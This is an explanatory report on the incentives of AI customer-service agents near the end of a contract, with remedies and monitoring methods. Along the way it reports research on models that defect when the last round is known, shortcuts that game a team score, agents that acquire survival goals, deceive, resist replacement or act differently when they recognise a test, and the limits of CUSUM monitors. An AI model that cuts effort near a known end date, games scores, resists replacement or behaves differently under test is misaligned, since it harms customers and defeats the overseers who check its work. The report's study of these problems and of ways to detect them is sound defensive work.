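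An offer of money affects models much less than points in a game do. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Promising payment for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy.

This study only partly tests effort, because the models already got every addition right, and a model that cannot solve a sudoku within its token limit cannot do so for money either. Trying harder also carried no penalty, so the models had no reason to hold back when nobody offered payment. In Malenfant's game, effort lowered a score that the model had been instructed to care about. Together, the two studies suggest that a model may respond to penalties written into its objective, but that a retailer can't improve service by promising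 the software a bonus.

Neither experiment had a series of periods with a known last one, so the results are evidence about whether models avoid burdensome effort but not about when they do so.

### The client can exploit the ending too

A client may also gain from behaving badly near the end of a contract. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an economic agent that chooses its effort based on what has paid best so far. When the client pays the agent a share of the value of each success, the client's best strategy is to pay well for a while and then pay nothing.

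In the main example, a success is worth 1 to the client. The agent can do nothing, make a half effort that costs the agent 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. If the client makes the same offer every month, it can earn at most 1/3 a month, or 4 over a year.

Now suppose the client pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for six months and then stops paying. During the first six months, the agent makes a full effort and the client earns about 2. According to the agent's record, half effort would have earned 1/6 a month over that period, a total of 1. Once the payments stop, half effort loses 1/6 a month, but its total stays above zero until the end of the year, so the agent keeps making a half effort for no pay. The client earns another 3, for a total of 5 instead of 4, and the agent's profit for the year is about zero.

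Paying first and stopping later depends on the client knowing when the contract will end. If the contract unexpectedly ran for eighteen months, the agent would give up after the twelfth, and the client would finish with 5, compared with 6 under steady payment. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the client's guaranteed advantage shrinks towards nothing as its uncertainty about the end date grows. More sophisticated learning methods also protect the agent completely. In some other examples, the same strategy leaves both sides better off than the best steady contract.

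The result applies more naturally to software that sets its own computing budget from past profits, since a vendor with an accounts department would notice that the payments had stopped. But a human client has cruder ways to take advantage of the end date. A retailer on a flat fee that does not plan to renew could send the agent a year's backlog of complaints in the last week of January. One that pays per resolved case could start disputing resolutions it used to accept, because near the end of the contract it has less to fear from a quarrel, just as the vendor has less to fear from dismissal.

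### Where the analogy breaks down

Some researchers apply principal-agent theory to the software itself. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) treats the language model as the agent and the firm that adopts it as the principal. It recommends benchmarks to uncover a model's hidden characteristics before the firm chooses it, and checks on its output to uncover hidden actions after that. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI agents can also acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and deceive people in pursuit of them.

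Checks are useful on either view, but payment is harder to apply to software, which earns no wages. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that a client would have to know what motivates the software, or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. Even if a model did want to survive, the end of one retailer's contract might not matter to it, because the same model would keep running for other clients. Su's proposal to give each agent a lasting record would artificially create a continuation value.

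Copies also complicate the theory for the vendor. Suppose it has twelve clients on the terms of the first example, with one contract ending each month, and runs one identical service for all of them. Shirking for a month would save it $24,000. The clients have between 0 and 11 months left after this one, so at $1,000 a month each, the vendor's future profit from them is $66,000. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would expect to lose $33,000 of this by shirking. That is more than it would save, so it works properly, even for the client in its last month.

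A vendor can thus cause an end-of-contract effect only by treating clients differently according to their end dates. This is easy to do, because the vendor knows every date and can usually give one client a cheaper model or a smaller computing budget without changing the service for others.

Reputation may restrain the vendor even then. In the last month of the first example, the vendor would still work if being caught cost it $4,000 of profit from other clients, such as four months' profit from one of them. Because its contracts overlap, some clients always have time left on theirs and could leave. But they have to hear about the bad work and believe it, and using a cheaper model for three weeks leaves little evidence.

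The largest difference between an AI agent and a human worker is that a developer can change the agent's dispositions without changing its rewards after deployment. In Malenfant's experiments, a small model, SmolLM3-3B, obtained the safety information and passed it on in 3.7 per cent of cases before training on examples of cooperation and 68.3 per cent afterwards.

Training can also remove the effort of looking things up. When an automatic method rewrote the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the team's score, success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent while look-ups fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions contained a shortcut that worked because the option that looked best was always the dangerous one in this version of the game. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke that pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed. A second method, which gave credit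 for a look-up only when it improved the result, produced look-ups every time and full success in all three versions.

A retailer that pays for results could get the same kind of shortcut from its vendor. The monthly figures would be excellent as long as complaints followed the usual pattern.

### Gaps in the contract and liability

The rule for effort depends on the retailer being able to act on what it sees, but often the contract gives it no grounds to do so. If the contract requires an answer within 24 hours but does not mention handover notes, the vendor can leave none and still comply fully. The retailer can then penalise the vendor only by refusing to renew, which does not deter a vendor that already expects no renewal. Gabison and Xian find a similar gap in the instructions a client gives an AI agent.

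Liability law fills part of the gap. In the United States, according to Gabison and Xian, the rules depend on whether a court regards the AI agent as a product or a service. If a defective product injures someone, that person can sue any firm in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. For a service, liability depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous.

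The retailer can be liable as well. A court could find it negligent in choosing or supervising the agent. Even if the retailer was not at fault, it could be liable for the agent's actions if it had enough control over the work. A client that hires an independent contractor is normally not liable in this second way. Much of this analysis is hypothetical, since Gabison and Xian wrote before such agents were in wide use.

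One early case outside the United States went against the client. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Liability can restrain a vendor after its last fee, because a customer harmed on 28 January can still sue in May. In the rule, expected damages replace the lost continuation value. This works for large harms, but few people will go to court over a $4 mug, so a vendor could neglect hundreds of small refunds in the final weeks with little fear of a lawsuit.

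Who finally pays depends on the contract. Gabison and Xian expect AI providers to resist open-ended liability because providers cannot foresee how clients will use the agents, and they recommend that the two sides divide the risk in advance. If the retailer accepts a low limit on the vendor's share, it bears most of the cost of January's mistakes, although the vendor's choices caused them.

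## Contract terms that reduce end-of-term incentives

In the monthly example, the vendor works properly when the effort costs no more than the chance of being caught doing poor work multiplied by the resulting loss. A client can therefore give the vendor something to lose after the last day, or prevent it from knowing which day is the last. The AI agent earns no fee, so it needs other terms that change its goals, its information or the actions it is allowed to take.

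| Remedy | Acts on | Tests on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback | Vendor | None known |
| Random or rolling ending | Vendor, and the agent if it knows the odds | Short games |
| Public record | Vendor, and an agent with no known last round | Games |
| Withholding the date | AI agent | Games |
| Scoring after expiry | AI agent, and the vendor if its pay depends on the score | None known |
| Lasting identity | AI agent | Only a simulator with programmed agents |
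| Handover duties | Both | None known |
| Limits on authority and resources | Both | Spending limits only |

### Holding back part of the fee

With a holdback, the client keeps part of the payment until after the contract ends, and the vendor forfeits it if the client discovers misconduct. In the last month of the example, the fee is $3,000, proper work costs the vendor $2,000, and the retailer detects shirking half the time. If the holdback is *H*, the vendor earns $1,000 + *H* by working and, on average, $3,000 + 0.5*H* by shirking. Working is at least as profitable as shirking when *H* is $4,000 or more.

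That is more than a month's fee, so delaying the last payment would not be enough. The retailer could instead withhold about $333 a month from February, which leaves the total price unchanged. At a borrowing rate of 10 per cent a year, waiting until 30 April for the money would cost the vendor about $280, far less than the $12,000 a year that a higher fee would cost the retailer.

The retailer has to hold the money for longer than it takes to discover misconduct, because customers may not complain again or return faulty goods until weeks after the contract ends. Suppose the retailer has a 50 per cent chance of eventually discovering January's neglect, but rarely discovers it at once. The holdback must then be at least $2,000 divided by the chance that the retailer discovers the neglect before releasing the money.

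| Release date | Chance that neglect has surfaced | Holdback needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 5% | $40,000 |
| 28 February | 20% | $10,000 |
| 31 March | 40% | $5,000 |
| 30 April | 50% | $4,000 |

A holdback released on the last day would have to exceed the whole year's fees of $36,000.

A holdback costs more if the retailer sometimes blames an honest vendor by mistake. If that would happen 10 per cent of the time, shirking raises the vendor's chance of losing the holdback by only 40 percentage points, so the holdback has to be $5,000. An honest vendor would then lose $500 on average and would probably add that to its price.

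The retailer might also falsely claim misconduct to keep the money, since by April it no longer needs the vendor's goodwill. A neutral third party could hold the money and judge any claims. If forfeited money went to the harmed customers, the retailer would gain less from a false claim.

Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that law enforcers post a bond, earn interest on it while they serve and lose it if their employer catches them in misconduct. In 1979 Edward Lazear argued that firms can discourage shirking by paying people less than they produce early in their careers and more later on, because a dismissed worker loses the later pay. Higher wages don't deter shirking on the last day, but a pension that the employer can withdraw does, and a holdback works the same way. Lazear's scheme also gives firms a reason to dismiss older workers before paying them what they were promised.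 Concern for its reputation discourages an employer that hires every year from breaking such promises, but may not discourage a retailer that rarely changes vendors.

A holdback affects the AI agent only through the vendor, which might respond by checking the agent's January refunds more carefully or by having the agent talk customers out of complaining before the release date. Su proposes paying the software itself from a "tenure reserve", which the client releases only if the agent stays in service for a minimum number of reviews. But the payments are credits for future computing, which would be useless to an agent that the vendor deletes on 31 January.

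### Random and rolling endings

Suppose the contract continues after each month with probability δ. A vendor that works properly earns $1,000 a month, so its continuation value is $1,000 × δ/(1 − δ) in every month. This reaches the necessary $4,000 when δ is 0.8. If the contract lasts twelve months on average, δ is 11/12 and the continuation value is $11,000, so the vendor works properly in every month, including the one that turns out to be the last.

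The contract's end date has to be random, with no latest possible date. If the contract must end by 30 April, a vendor whose contract lasts until April knows that it is the last month. If the retailer picks the date, the vendor can look for signs that the end is near, such as meetings with rival vendors.

The retailer also has to keep a replacement ready, because changing vendors takes three weeks. A notice period would give it time to switch, but the vendor would again know when the contract ends. Under a rolling contract with three months' notice, the vendor in the example would work for one month after receiving notice and shirk for the last two. Shorter notice leaves less time for shirking but less time for the handover.

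People sometimes gamble on when a random ending will come. Duffy and colleagues had people play 24 prisoner's dilemma games against a computer. The players knew the chance that each game would continue after every round. They also knew that once they defected, the computer would defect for the rest of the game, so switching to defection partway through was never the best plan.

Most players nevertheless cooperated for a while and then defected for good in at least one game, as if they expected the game to end. This was true of 78 per cent of 100 students, 69 per cent of 149 online workers and 75 per cent of another 101 students, who played longer games. The pattern became more common with practice, rising from 10 to 14 per cent of games in the first group and from 8 to 12 per cent among the online workers. Some cases were probably mistakes, because many players also went back to cooperating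 after defecting, which could only lose them points against this opponent.

One student defected in the sixth round of each of two games that had an 85 per cent chance of continuing after every round. The first game ended in that round, so the student gained 45 points by defecting. The second lasted fifteen rounds, and the student scored 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

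A vendor's managers could make the same mistake if they feel that a contract has run so long that it must end soon. It is unclear whether AI agents do this. Pal and colleagues tested random endings by asking models about single decisions, so their tests could not have detected it.

### Public records

Fear of losing other clients can keep the vendor working in its last month, but only if those clients hear about bad work and believe it. A public record makes both more likely.

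Zhu and colleagues tested how public reports affect giving among AI agents. Nine copies of a model met in changing pairs, and no pair met twice. In each meeting, one agent could give up 1 point so that the other gained 5. In some versions, the recipient then posted a public message about the giver's choice, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers prompted every agent to pursue its own long-term interest. The table shows how often the agents gave, averaged over five runs.

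| Model | No messages, no stated end | Messages, no stated end | Messages, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |

Messages made all eight models generous most of the time when the prompt stated no end. But when the agents knew which round was last, six of the eight almost never gave, even though their behaviour was still public. A public record is therefore a poor way to restrain an AI agent that knows its work is about to end, though it can still restrain the vendor, which will keep looking for clients.

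Some of the messages were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly thanked a player that had just refused to give, and Qwen3-235B accused a generous player of refusing. Zhu and colleagues also added two players that never gave but praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Most models still scored higher than the two added players, because they compared the messages with their own experience. A retailer choosing its first AI vendor has no such experience.

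The wording of the messages mattered too. When a bare 1 or 0 replaced them, cooperation fell sharply unless the players had agreed on what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then. A star rating for an AI service could be just as hard to interpret. A record that describes the final month separately, and is published only after late complaints have come in, would be more useful. Clients may also distort their reports, for example by threatening a bad review in January to win a discount.

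### Withholding the date from the AI agent

Both versions of the giving game stopped after 36 rounds. They differed only in their prompts: one set gave this number, and the other said the rounds would continue indefinitely. Giving by DeepSeek's reasoning model was 0 per cent with the first set and 100 per cent with the second. A client could therefore prevent an end-of-contract effect in some models by not telling its agent the end date.

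Withholding the software contract's end date from the agent need not make its planning much worse, because few of its decisions should depend on that date. The retailer could give tasks that do depend on it, such as writing up open cases, to a separate copy of the agent that knows the date, and withhold it from the copies that handle refunds and prices.

An agent that isn't told the contract's end date may still infer it, for example from a rival vendor's email or a sudden request for handover notes. Hiding the date from the agent also doesn't restrain the vendor, which knows the date because it signed the contract.

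Withholding a date is easier to defend than giving a false one. An agent that wrongly expects to still be working in spring may promise a supplier that it will follow up in March, so a false date can mislead people outside the firm. If models learn that operators often lie about end dates, they have less reason to believe a true end date or a true promise of renewal. A retailer can avoid both problems by openly telling the agent that it will not receive contract dates and should act in the shop's long-term interest.

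### Scoring results after the contract ends

If the agent's objective includes results after 31 January, the agent can still have a reason to treat customers well in the last week, even if it knows the end date. The retailer's contract has to specify which results count and for how long.

| Area | What counts | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Refund claims made by 31 January | Valid claims that the agent refused, or approved but never paid | 28 February |
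| Goods sold in January | Returns of faulty or wrongly described goods within 30 days | 2 March |
| Complaints closed in January | Customers who write again about the same problem within 60 days | 1 April |
| Dealings with suppliers | Unpaid debts, and promises that the shop cannot keep | Each due date |
| Cancellations the agent prevented | Customers who leave anyway within 90 days | 1 May |
| Card payments | Disputes that customers raise with their bank within 120 days and win | 31 May |
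| Unsold stock | Expected resale value, less storage | Valued on 31 January |

The score does not have to capture every loss. If refusing a $4 refund costs the shop $2 a week, as in the earlier example, a score that covers the next three weeks is enough to deter the refusal. The score should cover the same length of time after every decision, so that the agent has no reason to treat any date differently.

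The retailer would have to track results for four months after the contract ends and separate the agent's mistakes from its successor's. The new vendor has an incentive to blame the old one for any customer complaints in February. The score should also count refunds that customers were not owed.

A score calculated in May can influence an agent that the vendor deleted in January only if the agent knew the scoring rule, or learned from it, before it acted. The vendor can put the rule in the agent's instructions and run training simulations for four months past the agent's last decision. It has a reason to do both if release of the holdback depends on the same score. In the experiments on last rounds and closing dates, scoring stopped at the end, so they provide no direct evidence of how models would respond to a later score.

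### A lasting identity for the agent

Su would have the agent keep its memory, record and privileges from one task to the next, so that its behaviour affects its own future. This helps at the end of a contract only if the record outlasts the contract. The vendor could carry the agent's score, but not the retailer's customer data, over to the next client. However, a dishonest vendor could attach a good record to a cheaper model, or delete a bad record and start again under a new name.

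The main objection is that such an agent has a reason to avoid replacement. If it had 4 points at stake, equivalent to the $4,000 that deters shirking in the monthly example, it would gain on average from trying to prevent its replacement whenever the attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success and meant giving up less than 2 points.

Scoring the agent after its contract expires avoids much of this danger because the agent can earn a good score without still running when the results come in. Some danger remains because an agent that expects its successor to do worse still has a reason to stay. The only evidence that persistence helps comes from Su's simulator, where the effects were small, and that is too little to justify giving a shop's agent a stake in its own survival.

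### Handover duties and limits on authority

A contract that requires a handover lets the retailer check some of the last month's work that would otherwise be hidden. It could require the vendor to supply notes on open complaints, goods on order, promises to customers and suppliers, and the reasons for any unusual prices. To test the notes, the retailer could pick twenty open cases at random and ask a member of staff to finish them from the notes alone. If the staff member succeeds, the retailer could pay the vendor a separate handover fee.

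The vendor will charge for handover work and has little reason to help a rival beyond what the contract requires. The agent's handover notes can also be neat but wrong, so staff should compare a sample with the original messages. The European Union's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, gives customers of cloud services at least 30 days to retrieve their data after switching provider, but raw data does not explain the agent's unfinished work.

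The retailer can also limit what the agent may do in its final weeks. Su describes five levels of authority: reading, drafting, sending messages, running code and paid services, and making commitments such as spending money. At the highest level, a person approves each action. Su intends agents to earn authority through good work, but the retailer could use the same levels to reduce it. From 11 January, the agent could keep paying refunds, but a person would have to approve every refusal and every promise that falls due after the contract ends. Checking 60 refusals at five minutes each would take five hours.

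Limiting what an agent can do near the end of a contract, for example by requiring staff approval for its actions, reduces harm whether the vendor or the agent causes it. However, misconduct could move to the days before the limits begin, and busy staff may approve every request without reading it. The software that carries out the agent's actions has to enforce the limits, because an agent can ignore a rule that appears only in its prompt.

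### Formal resource contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) turns limits of this kind into a formal contract that software can enforce. The contract specifies what the agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools it may use, its budget, how long the contract lasts, what counts as success and which events end the contract. An agent that delegates work to others cannot give them budgets that add up to more than its own.

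In Ye and Tan's design, a separate monitor checks the agent's use of resources after each action and stops the agent if it exceeds a limit. They stop agents instead of punishing them because most agents exist for only one task and have no future that a penalty could affect. The monitor cannot interrupt a call to a model, since the token count arrives only after the call ends. In one run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

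In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it, with and without a contract. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, which could be chance (p = 0.13) or a real loss. Average use was far below the contract's 50,000-token budget, so much of the reduction probably came from other terms, such as a limit of three rounds of revision instead of six.

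These experiments tested spending limits, not how agents behave near a known end date. The framework could even make agents more likely to change their behaviour as the contract ends, because it lets them check how much of their time has passed.

The rule for success could also let an agent neglect the handover. Each condition has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the conditions it meets reach a threshold. If the weights add up to 1, the threshold is 0.9 and handover notes have a weight of 0.1, the agent can skip the notes and still succeed. The retailer would have to give the notes a weight above 0.1 to make them compulsory.

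## Monitoring for behaviour changes near the end date

A holdback deters poor work in January only if the retailer can detect the poor work and rule out other explanations for it. Both are harder at the end of a contract than in the middle.

### Why a January change is hard to see

An agent may handle too few cases near the end date to show clearly whether its behaviour has changed. If a shop's agent handles two refund claims a day, it will handle 28 in the last two weeks. An agent that normally approves 70 per cent of claims would approve between 15 and 24 of 28 claims in about 95 per cent of two-week periods, so 16 approvals would be weak evidence of a change.

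The mix of claims changes too. Suppose the agent approves 90 per cent of claims for faulty goods and 30 per cent of claims from people who changed their minds after the return period. In autumn, two claims in three are for faulty goods, and the overall approval rate is 70 per cent. After Christmas the proportions reverse and the overall rate falls to 50 per cent, even though the agent still approves each kind of claim at the same rate as before.

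Much of the harm appears only after the contract has expired, so January looks better than it was. On 28 February, customers from January have had between four and eight weeks to complain again, while customers from October have had at least four months. A fair comparison counts only the complaints that arrive within the same number of days after each case.

A model update can also change behaviour, as the replacement of Claude Opus 4.5 nine days before the end of the contract might.

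### Comparing contracts by days remaining

A vendor with many clients has contracts that end in different months, so it can separate the effect of the end date from the effect of the season. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) describes the usual first step: replacing the calendar date with the time since or until the event, in this case the end of the contract. Ten days before the end is 21 January for one client and 20 June for another. If approvals drop at that point in both contracts, the season is unlikely to explain it.

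The next step is to compare clients near their end dates with clients in the same weeks who have months left. Let A₀ and A₁ be the approval rates of the expiring group before and during its final month, and B₀ and B₁ the rates of the other group in the same two periods. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

| Group | November | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
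| Contracts ending 31 January | 70% | 52% | −18 points |
| Contracts ending in June or later | 72% | 64% | −8 points |

The estimated effect is −18 − (−8) = −10 percentage points. The other 8 points of the fall affected everyone and probably came from the season. If each percentage is based on 400 claims, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −19 to −1. With 200 claims it runs from −23 to +3, so chance could explain the whole difference. Both intervals assume that the claims are independent, but if the expiring group contains only three clients, a new returns policy at one of them could produce the result.

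*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) distinguishes controls that never experience the event from controls that have not experienced it yet. Clients on rolling contracts with no end date are "never" controls, and clients whose contracts run until August are "not yet" controls. The software the paper examines uses only "never" controls by default when it can. For AI contracts, "not yet" controls may be better, because clients who avoid fixed terms may differ from the retailer in size or type of business.

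Most such studies look for an effect after the event, but here the effect comes before it. *{did2s}* (2021), a guide to one of these methods, recommends setting the start of the event earlier when people can anticipate it. An analyst using the vendor's data could treat the last 60 days of each contract as the event, and exclude any client in that period from the controls.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) simulates a case that breaks this assumption, in which one group's results rise by 0.5 a period relative to the other's throughout and the event has no effect. Comparing the last period before the event with the tenth period after its start would still give an apparent effect of 5. The same could happen if clients who intend to leave were already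 receiving worse service in September. A chart of the gap between the groups in earlier months would help, since a gap that widens steadily from August is poor evidence of an end-of-contract effect in January.

A model update that reaches all clients on the same day largely cancels out of the comparison. If the vendor gives a cheaper model only to clients who are about to leave, the decline appears in the comparison as an effect of the end date, which is correct because the vendor chose those clients by their end dates.

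The retailer's main difficulty is having only one contract. The vendor holds the data on the others and has little reason to share bad results. An independent auditor or a group of clients could pool the figures. The retailer could also run a small comparison of its own by buying the service for clothes until 31 January and for household goods until 30 April, although this would work only if refund claims in the two departments followed similar trends.

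### A running test for refund approvals

Comparing monthly averages can delay the discovery of a change, because good results from early in the month hide bad ones from the end. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, make this point about surgeons' results and recommend a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which updates a running total after every case.

For refund approvals that might fall from 70 to 50 per cent, each case adds the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at the lower rate:

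- an approval adds ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34
- a refusal adds ln(0.5/0.3) = +0.51

The total never goes below zero, so a long run of normal months cannot offset a later change. Two refusals raise the total from zero to 1.02, and an approval then lowers it to 0.69. The retailer investigates when the total reaches a threshold, such as 5, which ten refusals in a row are enough to reach.

While the approval rate is 70 per cent, the total falls by 0.082 per case on average, apart from the effect of the floor at zero. At 50 per cent it rises by 0.087. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) calculates the time to an alarm by dividing the chart's history into cycles, each of which starts at zero and ends either back at zero or at the threshold. The average time to an alarm is the average length of a cycle divided by the chance that a cycle ends at the threshold. Wald's approximation simplifies the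 calculation by assuming that the total lands exactly on those limits. For a threshold *h*, it gives

cases to an alarm after the change = (*h* + e^(−*h*) − 1)/0.087

cases between false alarms = (e^*h* − *h* − 1)/0.082.

| Threshold | Cases to alarm | Days at 20 cases a day | Days at 2 cases a day | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 1.2 | 12 | 200 |
| 4 | 35 | 1.7 | 17 | 600 |
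| 5 | 46 | 2.3 | 23 | 1,700 |
| 6 | 57 | 2.9 | 29 | 4,800 |

A shop with 20 claims a day and a threshold of 5 would notice the change in two or three days and have a false alarm about every twelve weeks. With the same threshold, a shop with two claims a day would take 23 days to notice. If its agent changed on 11 January, the alarm would come in early February on average, after the contract had ended. The small shop could lower its threshold to 3 in January, since investigating a false alarm takes little work.

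The true run lengths are somewhat longer than these because Wald's approximation ignores how far the total overshoots the threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, a single refusal can take the total from 4.9 to 5.4. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) found that, for a similar test, the approximation could considerably understate the time between false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a proven minimum of e^*h*, or 148 cases at a threshold of 5, which is much lower than the approximation.

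An error in the normal rate matters more. If the seasonal rate in January is actually 65 per cent, not the assumed 70, false alarms come about every 380 cases, or every 19 days in the busy shop. The chart is also slow to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. A fall to 60 per cent would trigger an alarm only after roughly 140 cases.

Hospitals have a similar problem when surgeons operate on sicker patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a chart in which the score for each result depends on the patient's risk before surgery. The same adjustment works for refunds. If the agent normally approves 90 per cent of claims for faulty goods, refusing one of them adds 0.72 to the total. Refusing a late change-of-mind claim, which it normally approves 30 per cent of the time, adds 0.19. With these scores, the change in the mix of claims after Christmas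 no longer pushes the total upwards.

The retailer can run a second total to watch for changes in the other direction, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes for surgery. This would catch an agent that started paying unwarranted refunds to close complaints before the deadline.

A CUSUM works better on the agent's yes-or-no decisions than on the text of its replies. Classical versions usually need to know how results vary before the change, or to assume a simple pattern, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) considers this impractical for free text. Even with decisions, cases can depend on one another. One bad batch of kettles could bring thirty similar claims in a day, and the chart would count them as thirty separate pieces of evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language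 Models* (2026) therefore suggests testing whether each result is unusual given the ones before it.

Rules tuned on one model can fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. It caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The CUSUM monitor needed so many turns to start up that it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first planned change. A monitor that the retailer switches on in mid-January could have the same problem.

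### End-date tests before launch and after updates

An end-date test compares an agent's behaviour on two versions of a case file that differ only in the stated end date, so the season and the customer mix cannot explain a difference. One version could give an end date 10 days away and the other 300 days away. Both should state the date in the same words and the same place, so that mentioning an end date cannot itself explain a difference. The test should use cases in which the date ought not to matter, such as valid refund claims. Pricing winter coats would be a bad choice because their price should fall in late January.

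The number of cases depends on how small a difference the retailer wants to find. For approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, a test at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases in each version. Telling 70 from 60 per cent takes about 356 per version, or 712 runs. Telling 70 from 50 per cent takes 93 per version, and 70 from 65 per cent takes 1,377.

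These must be different claims, because running ten claims 36 times each would show precisely how the agent treats those ten but little about how it treats the rest.

Giving both versions the same claims can reduce the number needed, because the retailer can then count the claims on which the decision changes. If the near date changes 11 per cent of decisions from approval to refusal and 1 per cent from refusal to approval, about 92 claims are enough. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and if that randomness raises the figures to 20 and 10 per cent, the test needs about 233 claims.

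With 80 per cent power, the test misses a real 10-point difference one time in five. An agent that ignores the date will fail one test in twenty by chance, so if the test is run after each of six updates, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 per cent. The retailer should repeat a failed test on new claims before acting on the result.

After a model update, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends running each test item several times, recording the results with the prompt and model version, and comparing them with limits the client set in advance. *RADE* (2026) measures change as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. Suppose a new version reverses its decision on 40 of 500 claims, 20 in each direction. The approval rate stays the same, but the measure is 8 per cent, and the retailer knows which 40 claims to read. The retailer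 should also run the old version twice to see how many decisions change by chance.

*RADE* recommends using both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one. Neither set would reveal a new sensitivity to end dates unless its cases state an end date, so this measure cannot replace the end-date test. This measure also misses changes in a reply's content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as a refusal that becomes rude.

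An update also invalidates the normal rate used in the CUSUM. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent after a model change until it passes a new validation and the operator has rebuilt the monitoring baseline. That is strict for a shop that needs to answer customers every day. Updating early is more practical, because a retailer that changes models on 22 January has nine days left to establish a new normal rate.

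The end-date test covers only the AI agent. A vendor could pass it in December with a strong model and give the retailer a weaker one in January, so the contract should require the vendor to record the model and computing budget for each case.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave worse or better in it. Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because it thought the customers were part of a simulation, while another model might be more careful when it suspects that someone is watching. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, though less reliably than people could.

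If an agent approves every claim whenever it suspects a test, both versions of an end-date test will show 100 per cent approval. The retailer could then wrongly conclude that the date has no effect.

An agent is less likely to recognise a test that uses real cases. When a live claim arrives, software could send a copy to a second instance of the agent that has been told a different end date, and record its decision without carrying it out. Both instances would see the same customer history, timestamps and spelling mistakes. The second instance's end date would be false, but it would not mislead any customer or supplier. The method will become less useful if models learn to expect false dates in such copies.

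The retailer can also compare the agent's decisions in the test with those in live work. If the agent approves 90 per cent of faulty-goods claims in the test and 75 per cent of similar claims from real customers, the test does not represent its normal behaviour. Asking the agent whether a case looks real is less reliable, because the question may make it suspect a test. The retailer should therefore put the question to separate copies of the agent that take no part in the test.

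### Audits and outcome records

Under the rule for effort given earlier, the chance of detection has to rise as the contract nears its end, because the vendor has less future profit to lose.

The table uses the earlier figures: careful work costs the vendor $2,000 a month, each remaining month is worth $1,000 to the vendor, and the retailer holds back $4,000. It assumes that poor effort spoils one complaint in twenty and that an auditor who reads a spoiled complaint always recognises it.

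| Month | Vendor's possible loss | Chance of detection needed | Complaints to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $15,000 | 13% | 3 |
| August 2026 | $9,000 | 22% | 5 |
| November 2026 | $6,000 | 33% | 8 |
| December 2026 | $5,000 | 40% | 10 |
| January 2027 | $4,000 | 50% | 14 |

Without the holdback, audits would not change the vendor's incentive in January, however many the retailer ran, unless the vendor hoped for renewal or worried about its reputation. Audits also catch honest mistakes. If even a careful agent mishandles one complaint in a hundred, a sample of 14 will contain at least one such error 13 per cent of the time. If the retailer finds one error, it should therefore check a larger sample before withholding any money.

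Su recommends random audits because an agent that can predict which claims will be checked can behave well on those alone. The vendor may know that the audit rate rises towards January, but not which complaints are in the sample. It is safest to draw the sample after the work is finished. The retailer can draw January's sample in February or March, when customers have had time to report problems.

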